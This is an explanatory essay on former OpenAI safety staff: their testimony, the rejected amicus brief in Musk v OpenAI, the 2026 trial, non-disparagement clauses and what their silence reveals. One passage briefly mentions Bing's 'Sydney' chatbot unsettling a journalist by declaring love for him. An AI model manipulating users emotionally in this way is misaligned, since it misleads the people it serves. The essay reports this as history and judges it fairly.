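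Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher then working at Hugging Face, agreed with Leike's complaint and thought it applied across the industry. She said companies like to have safety teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but usually exclude those teams from critical decisions. Safety staff seldom rise to positions where they could change this, she said, because it is hard to win promotion for preventing a scandal when nobody can prove it would have happened. At Google she had therefore tried to turn ethical work into something the company could launch, and she helped invent model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

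David Evan Harris had spent five years at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams, neither of which still existed. He confirmed Mitchell's point about promotion, saying he had heard of companies asking staff to show that they had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. He also said he knew of a metaphor used at two or more of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies and a company is safe as long as another is slower. On this view, a company should spend only slightly more on safety than the competitor that spends least.

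The four witnesses had different concerns. Harris worked on election interference, faked images and harm to children, and told Blumenthal that the date when AI would match people "might not be that important". Mitchell doubted that human-level intelligence was a meaningful goal and preferred that developers build systems for particular tasks. Toner and Saunders worried about AGI itself. But all four wanted outside scrutiny and better protection for whistleblowers, which makes their recommendations harder to dismiss as the product of a single view of AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence about any one lab, because they had worked at different companies.

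### The brief by twelve former employees

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and paid for most of its early work. He later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission. By then, OpenAI had placed most of its business in a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled, and it planned to restructure further.

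On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees, including Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell and Jacob Hilton, asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to a case. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that most of the twelve had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy. NBC San Diego quotes their central argument, that a restructuring that ended the nonprofit's control "would fundamentally violate its mission".

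Lawyers could have made that argument from public documents, but the former employees could also describe how OpenAI had used the mission internally. According to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), they recalled that the company had presented its unusual structure to job candidates as a reason to join, and that Altman had stressed the importance of nonprofit oversight at a company-wide meeting in late 2020.

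The timing of that meeting matters because OpenAI was losing staff. Adler joined in December 2020, when the company had about 180 employees. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he says that within about a week his manager, Mira Murati, called to tell him that a group was leaving to found Anthropic. More people left over the next two or three months, and he remembers wondering whether OpenAI would still be able to build its systems. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, concluded from Adler's account that the leaders had held the company together largely by reaffirming its nonprofit status and its mission. If so, Altman's remarks about oversight helped persuade people to stay. Well over a hundred people should be able to confirm or deny that the meeting took place.

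The brief also mentioned "merge and assist", a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The twelve feared that an ordinary for-profit company would have no reason to keep this promise. Their judgement is reasonable, because investors do not usually pay a company to assist its competitors.

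One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration in his own name. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov had concluded that the charter was a "smoke screen" that helped attract idealistic staff but did not really limit the company. Altman's signature on the holding company's documents is consistent with Markov's account but does not prove it. Markov's view of the charter depends on how he read Altman's motives, and a colleague in the same meetings might have read those motives differently.

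Markov worked at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. However sincere the others were, their evidence would help Musk, who had his own AI company. OpenAI had countersued him that week, accusing him of trying to slow down its business for his own benefit.

OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. It was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its effects on society as well as its profits. OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, had the same structure. That was a fair point about hypocrisy, but it did not answer the twelve's main complaint, which was about the nonprofit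 losing control. A public benefit corporation can exist with or without a nonprofit in charge.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* quotes her as saying that it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She was deciding whether to dismiss parts of the case. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so more facts are of little use. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group, which argued mainly about the public interest. The former employees' facts were more useful to outsiders, who could already read plenty of arguments about the public interest but had no other source for what happened in the meetings.

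The brief remained in the public court file despite the refusal. In early May 2025, less than a month after the twelve submitted it, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Labenz thought this looked like a clear win for Adler and the others, although many people who followed the company suspected a trick. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the brief contributed to the decision. The company was also facing Musk's lawsuit, and Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the case too.

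### Evidence at the trial

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the judge soon limited what former safety staff could say. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News. Witnesses could discuss safety only where it affected Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. A witness who knew in detail how the company tested its models might therefore have had little chance to talk about it.

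Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she linked the break-up of the safety teams directly to the lawsuit, saying that it "would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done". She had not said in her 2024 farewell message that the company might fail at its mission without such work. Most of the rest of her evidence had already appeared in that message or in news coverage of the two teams.

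According to the report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her own team and Superalignment. The part about Superalignment is probably wrong, because the company had already dissolved that team in May. Campbell may have misremembered, or the reporter may have combined two separate events.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. If the mission required Microsoft's computers, then commercial products and investors were a way of pursuing it and not a betrayal. Campbell agreed that the company needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

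That answer protects her argument but is hard to accept in full. OpenAI's mission includes building AGI that benefits everyone, and Leike's team had complained that even safety research was short of computing power. She might reasonably think that OpenAI could serve humanity without racing to build the largest models, but she would then have to explain who would pay for the chips her Superalignment colleagues had wanted. Her colleagues who wrote essays never had to deal with this question in public, and the exchange shows that cross-examination can be useful even when the witness reveals little.

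Ilya Sutskever, who had led Superalignment with Leike, also testified, though he had been chief scientist and a director as well. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Murati and Toner when they cross-examined Altman about his honesty.

Executives and directors could say more about Altman's honesty than safety researchers could. Murati, the former technology chief, testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In a video deposition, which is sworn evidence recorded before a trial, the former director Natasha McCauley told the jury that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, and had heard of other people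 at the company copying his dishonesty. Much of this was second-hand, but it came from people who had dealt with Altman regularly, which most safety researchers had not.

Some of the most striking allegations were not evidence from insiders. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that a nonprofit's board could not accept it if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer had no knowledge of what had happened and was giving his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, hoped to prove. Someone who saw only a headline could easily mistake the lawyer's assumption for a former employee's disclosure.

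OpenAI had its own witnesses on safety. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reports that the company's "chief futurist" recalled questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety in front of the staff, and that Musk had called him a "jackass". He was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. He still worked at OpenAI, which gave him a reason to defend it, but he also spoke as an insider, and his testimony damaged Musk's attempt to present himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose.

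Both sides made their closing arguments on 14 May. The jury would vote first and the judge would make the final decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Because the judge had kept the wider safety questions out of the trial, the verdict is little evidence of whether Campbell was right that OpenAI had neglected necessary work. Musk said he planned to appeal.

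## What former staff left unsaid, and how to read their silence

Rosie Campbell's 2024 farewell message mentioned only unsettling changes at OpenAI, so its readers could not tell whether she had any specific cases in mind. She later gave an example when she testified in Musk's lawsuit, saying that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

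Former staff say little about five subjects in particular. They rarely explain why, so the reasons in the table are inferred from their contracts, their circumstances and the few explanations they have given.

| Subject | What the texts offer instead | Likeliest reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | General remarks about how far ahead the labs are | Contract, or ignorance if the author left long before |
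| Training methods | Public trends in computing power and algorithms | Contract, and caution about helping less careful developers |
| Full results of safety tests | Comparisons of reports that the labs published | Contract, and caution about helping attackers |
| Named decisions | Complaints about priorities | Contract, and loyalty to the people involved |
| Disagreements inside safety teams | Remarks that colleagues share the author's worries | Loyalty to colleagues who still work there |

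Caution is a good reason to withhold some details. Full results from a bioweapons test might show an attacker which requests get past a model's defences. Even the Right to Warn letter accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. But it is hard to see how anyone could misuse the name of an executive who skipped a safety review, so contracts and loyalty are better explanations for leaving it out.

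Jan Leike's resignation thread left out a disagreement of this kind. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported Sam Altman's idea for a chip venture that would need five to seven trillion dollars. Altman told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the plan had approval. Leike resigned three months later without mentioning the plan or his message in the thread. The story appears in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. The plan was already public when Leike resigned, so describing the dispute would have endangered nobody, but his message was internal and therefore confidential.

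The same episode shows how much employees may not know. Many of OpenAI's staff learned about the chip venture from the newspaper. If one of them later wrote an essay about the company's plans and left out an important one, ignorance could explain the omission.

Some of what former staff leave unsaid becomes public only years later. Before he left to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. His top demand was to keep the "merge and assist" promise in OpenAI's charter. Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. The article came out more than five years after Amodei left, when he was running one of OpenAI's main competitors.

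### Barnes's three pressures

Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's exit agreement and later worked at METR, gave the most useful first-hand account of why people keep quiet. In her comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that many researchers and lab employees, including herself, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly with anyone but a few people they trusted. She described three main pressures.

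The first reason for silence was confidentiality, which covers any criticism based on what somebody saw inside a lab. The second was the labs' informal power. A lab can become less keen to collaborate on research with a critic, or enforce its confidentiality rules on that person more strictly. It can also make life harder for the critic's colleagues and collaborators, fire them, or lie to other employees about the critic's conduct. The third was a wish to remain a researcher and neutral expert rather than become a campaigner.

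Informal power may be the hardest of the three to remove. OpenAI could cancel a clause by email, but it has no similar way to guarantee that a lab will still want to work with a researcher next year. Informal power also affects people who would happily take risks for themselves, because what they publish might hurt a friend who still works at the lab.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal suggests why staff might take such threats seriously. In a podcast interview that Zvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he said that he had written a memo about OpenAI's weak security, and that the company gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, it told him that the memo was why he wasn't just getting another warning. Its main official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside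 researchers. This is only his side, though Zvi had seen no denial more than a week after the interview. Colleagues who believed him would have learned that raising a security problem with the board could help get them fired.

Staying silent to remain neutral is easier to defend, because an evaluator who regularly attacks one company will struggle to convince anybody that her tests of its models are fair. But outsiders cannot easily tell this silence from silence caused by fear.

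Barnes wrote that the risk of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before, after pledging to donate 80% of it. But she thought signing the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signed so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Two years later, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. If METR's reputation for discretion helped it get that access, the 2026 disclosures may have been possible partly because of some of the earlier silence.

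Money mattered even less to one former employee who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit and staff had no equity. After being released from the non-disparagement clause, this person still asked OpenAI for permission to say that the clause had existed, and admitted to having perhaps been "unusually cautious or pedantic". Safety staff may well be more careful than most people about keeping promises, which would make a secrecy term especially effective on them.

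### The complaint that the whistleblowers gave no details

On the day the Right to Warn letter appeared, Casey Newton of Platformer wrote that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. He found only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo in the New York Times article about the letter. Newton sympathised with people who warn about problems before they happen, but he thought such letters failed to connect their general alarm to the companies' products and decisions. He preferred the 165 pages that Aschenbrenner published the same day.

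Newton acknowledged the letter's own reply, which was that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented staff from voicing their concerns, except to the companies that might be failing to deal with them.

That answers only part of Newton's complaint. He also objected that the signatories had little to say about what safe development would look like in practice, which they could have described in general terms without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Not every signatory had a secret to keep, either. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, said he signed on principle and had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employer.

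Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, criticised the letter from the opposite direction. He thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to publish confidential information on their own judgement, which could be "outright dangerous". According to Achiam, lab leaders had long tolerated and even supported staff who worried in public about AGI, as long as they didn't share confidential information. If he was right, the vague warnings that Newton found tedious were the kind that labs allowed.

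Zvi doubted that there was only one red line, and the letter's signatures support his doubt. The letter contained no confidential information, yet all four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. They evidently expected that being associated with it would hurt them in some way, even though it kept to Achiam's rule.

### Kokotajlo's claim about Bing

According to Platformer, Kokotajlo complained that some of his colleagues thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before anyone had tested it adequately. Microsoft flatly denied it. Readers in June 2024 had to weigh that denial against a former employee's hedged account of what his colleagues believed.

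Part of the story about the Indian tests was already public. Fortune (2023) reported in February 2023 that users in India appeared to have encountered Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, months before it unsettled a New York Times columnist by declaring its love for him. Kokotajlo's complaint added the suspicion that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that nobody had tested it properly first.

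Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, as the Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports. By then, Helen Toner had cited the incident in her Senate testimony.

According to the New Yorker article, OpenAI's own board found out from an employee, who took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had skipped a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time who later signed the Right to Warn letter, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test.

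The claim turned out to be correct, although Newton reported it and the denial fairly and was right that it looked thin. Microsoft's reversal is the best evidence for the part about GPT-4, because the company had nothing to gain by contradicting its own spokesman. The New Yorker's account and Campbell's sworn testimony support the part about the missing review, but neither shows how harmful the test was.

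Kokotajlo may have hedged because he was cautious about his confidentiality agreement or because he had only second-hand knowledge. Either way, his wording made an accurate claim easy to dismiss. A company's denial deserves some weight, since the company can check its own records, but this case is a reason to wait and see whether the denial holds up under further questioning.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that Mira Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony is much more specific than the complaints about safety culture in the 2024 resignation statements. Murati had been in the conversation, and a lawyer had asked her about it directly.

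### Saunders's "no comment"

In spring 2024 William Saunders, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as William_S, described his work at OpenAI and gave the date of his resignation. One reader asked what had made him resign and why he was announcing it now. Another asked him to say more about why he was posting, and he replied, "No comment." A third guessed that he had signed a confidentiality agreement that forbade him to mention the agreement itself.

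Readers learned more from his reply than they would have from silence. A contented former employee who is asked directly why he left can easily cite a new job or a need for rest. Someone who publicly announces his resignation and then declines to explain it probably wants people to notice, though he may just value his privacy.

Saunders did have serious criticisms. He had signed the Right to Warn letter by early June, and in September he told senators about the security holes around GPT-4. He began to speak soon after OpenAI released former staff from the non-disparagement clause, which suggests that the clause had helped keep him quiet. But it can't be the whole explanation, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement when he told senators about a weakness he had seen inside the company. The other signatories and the Senate's invitation may also have made it easier to speak.

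His case is also unusually convenient. People remember his "no comment" because he later broke his silence. A former employee who gave the same answer but had no complaints would never have become an example.

Praise can be as hard to interpret as silence. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI saying he was confident that it would build safe AGI. The previous year, he had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to persuade his fellow directors that Altman and Greg Brockman should not be running the company. He had concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". He may have changed his mind, but according to Kelsey Piper he also had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, so his farewell is weak evidence that he did.

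### The list of more than 500 possible signatories

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists former OpenAI staff, partly using data from a project called AI Watch, and estimates that more than 500 of them might have signed the exit agreement. To make silence easier to interpret, it invites anybody on the list who is free to criticise the company to say so in public.

The idea came from the "warrant canary". The US government can order a company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to reveal the order. Some companies therefore state on their websites that they have never received such an order, and delete the statement if one arrives. Former OpenAI staff had made no such statement in advance, so the proposal relied on comparing those who spoke up with those who didn't. If Bob and Joe announce that they are free to speak and Alice says nothing, readers may start to wonder whether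 Alice is.

The list named some people in sensitive jobs, including Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The authors doubted that anybody could properly evaluate or regulate AI companies while legally barred from criticising one of them. But being on the list did not mean that someone had signed a non-disparagement agreement. The authors removed three people from their examples, including Geoffrey Irving, after the three said they had not signed one.

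Hilton thought the authors exaggerated the danger. People in these jobs usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway, because they don't want to seem partisan. Some had to give up their equity. He argued that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had enforced the agreement, so the agreement's main effect depended on how restricted each person felt. Some signatories may not have noticed the clause.

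Other commenters answered that the public cannot know what influences an official, so even if an agreement never affected someone's work, outsiders would have no good reason to take that person's word for it. This seems right. An official can easily remedy the problem by disclosing an obligation to OpenAI, much as they would disclose owning its shares, provided the agreement does not require them to hide it.

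The list was a poor way to find out who was still bound. Hilton suggested why people who had been released might not announce it. Some were still deciding what to say, some worried about the remaining legal ambiguity, and most did not want to be associated with a controversy. Others had no wish to criticise their former employer, so they did not think their situation mattered much. Piper's private conversations convinced her that OpenAI had released nearly everyone who had no mutual agreement. If so, most of the people who never announced their release were free anyway, and Alice's silence is very weak evidence about her contract.

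### How much silence should change a reader's mind

An invented example shows why it matters whether someone is free to speak. Suppose that of 200 former employees, 100 have serious criticism of a lab, and the other 100 have none and always stay silent. Before hearing from anyone, a reader would give each a 50% chance of being a critic.

If the employees have all signed a non-disparagement clause, perhaps 95 of the 100 critics stay silent, along with the 100 others. The chance that a silent person has serious criticism is then 95 in 195, or about 49%. That is almost the same as the 50% chance for the whole group, so a reader learns almost nothing from the silence.

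If they are all free to speak, perhaps only 40 of the critics stay silent. The silent group is then 40 critics and 100 others, so the chance that a silent person is a critic falls to 40 in 140, or about 29%. In that case, silence is modest evidence that a person is satisfied.

A secrecy term prevents the reader from knowing which of these calculations applies. If half of all former employees are bound and the reader does not know which half, the answer lies in between, at about 40%. OpenAI's secrecy term may have hidden criticism, and it also made the silence of satisfied former employees who were free to speak weaker evidence in the company's favor.

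The most doubtful assumption is that only 40 of the 100 free critics stay silent. Barnes's account suggests that confidentiality, informal pressure and the wish to seem neutral keep many critics quiet even without a non-disparagement clause. If 80 stay silent, the chance falls only to about 44%, and freeing people from the clause makes little difference to what outsiders can infer from silence. OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 would then have removed a smaller obstacle than the publicity suggested.

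### What companies and outside evaluators now disclose

By late 2026, official reports had begun to cover some of the subjects that former staff avoided. AI companies and outside evaluators published accounts of what unreleased models had done in particular incidents. A company may waive its own confidentiality, and an evaluator can negotiate permission in advance, but an employee who posted the same details without permission would be breaking a contract. People who left in 2024 could not have described these incidents anyway, which happened long after they had gone.

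Official reports are less useful for learning who made a decision and who objected to it. A company has little reason to disclose an argument between its chief executive and its safety staff, and an evaluator may never hear about one. The public has learned about the disputes at OpenAI mostly from journalists and witnesses in court.

Official statements can also be accurate but omit the most important fact. In 2023 Microsoft told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up the Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021 to review models before their first release or later deployment, and had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. That may well be true of the version that OpenAI released in March 2023. But most readers would have concluded that the board had reviewed the model before any member of the public used it. Microsoft did not mention that people in India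 had already been talking to an early version through Bing.
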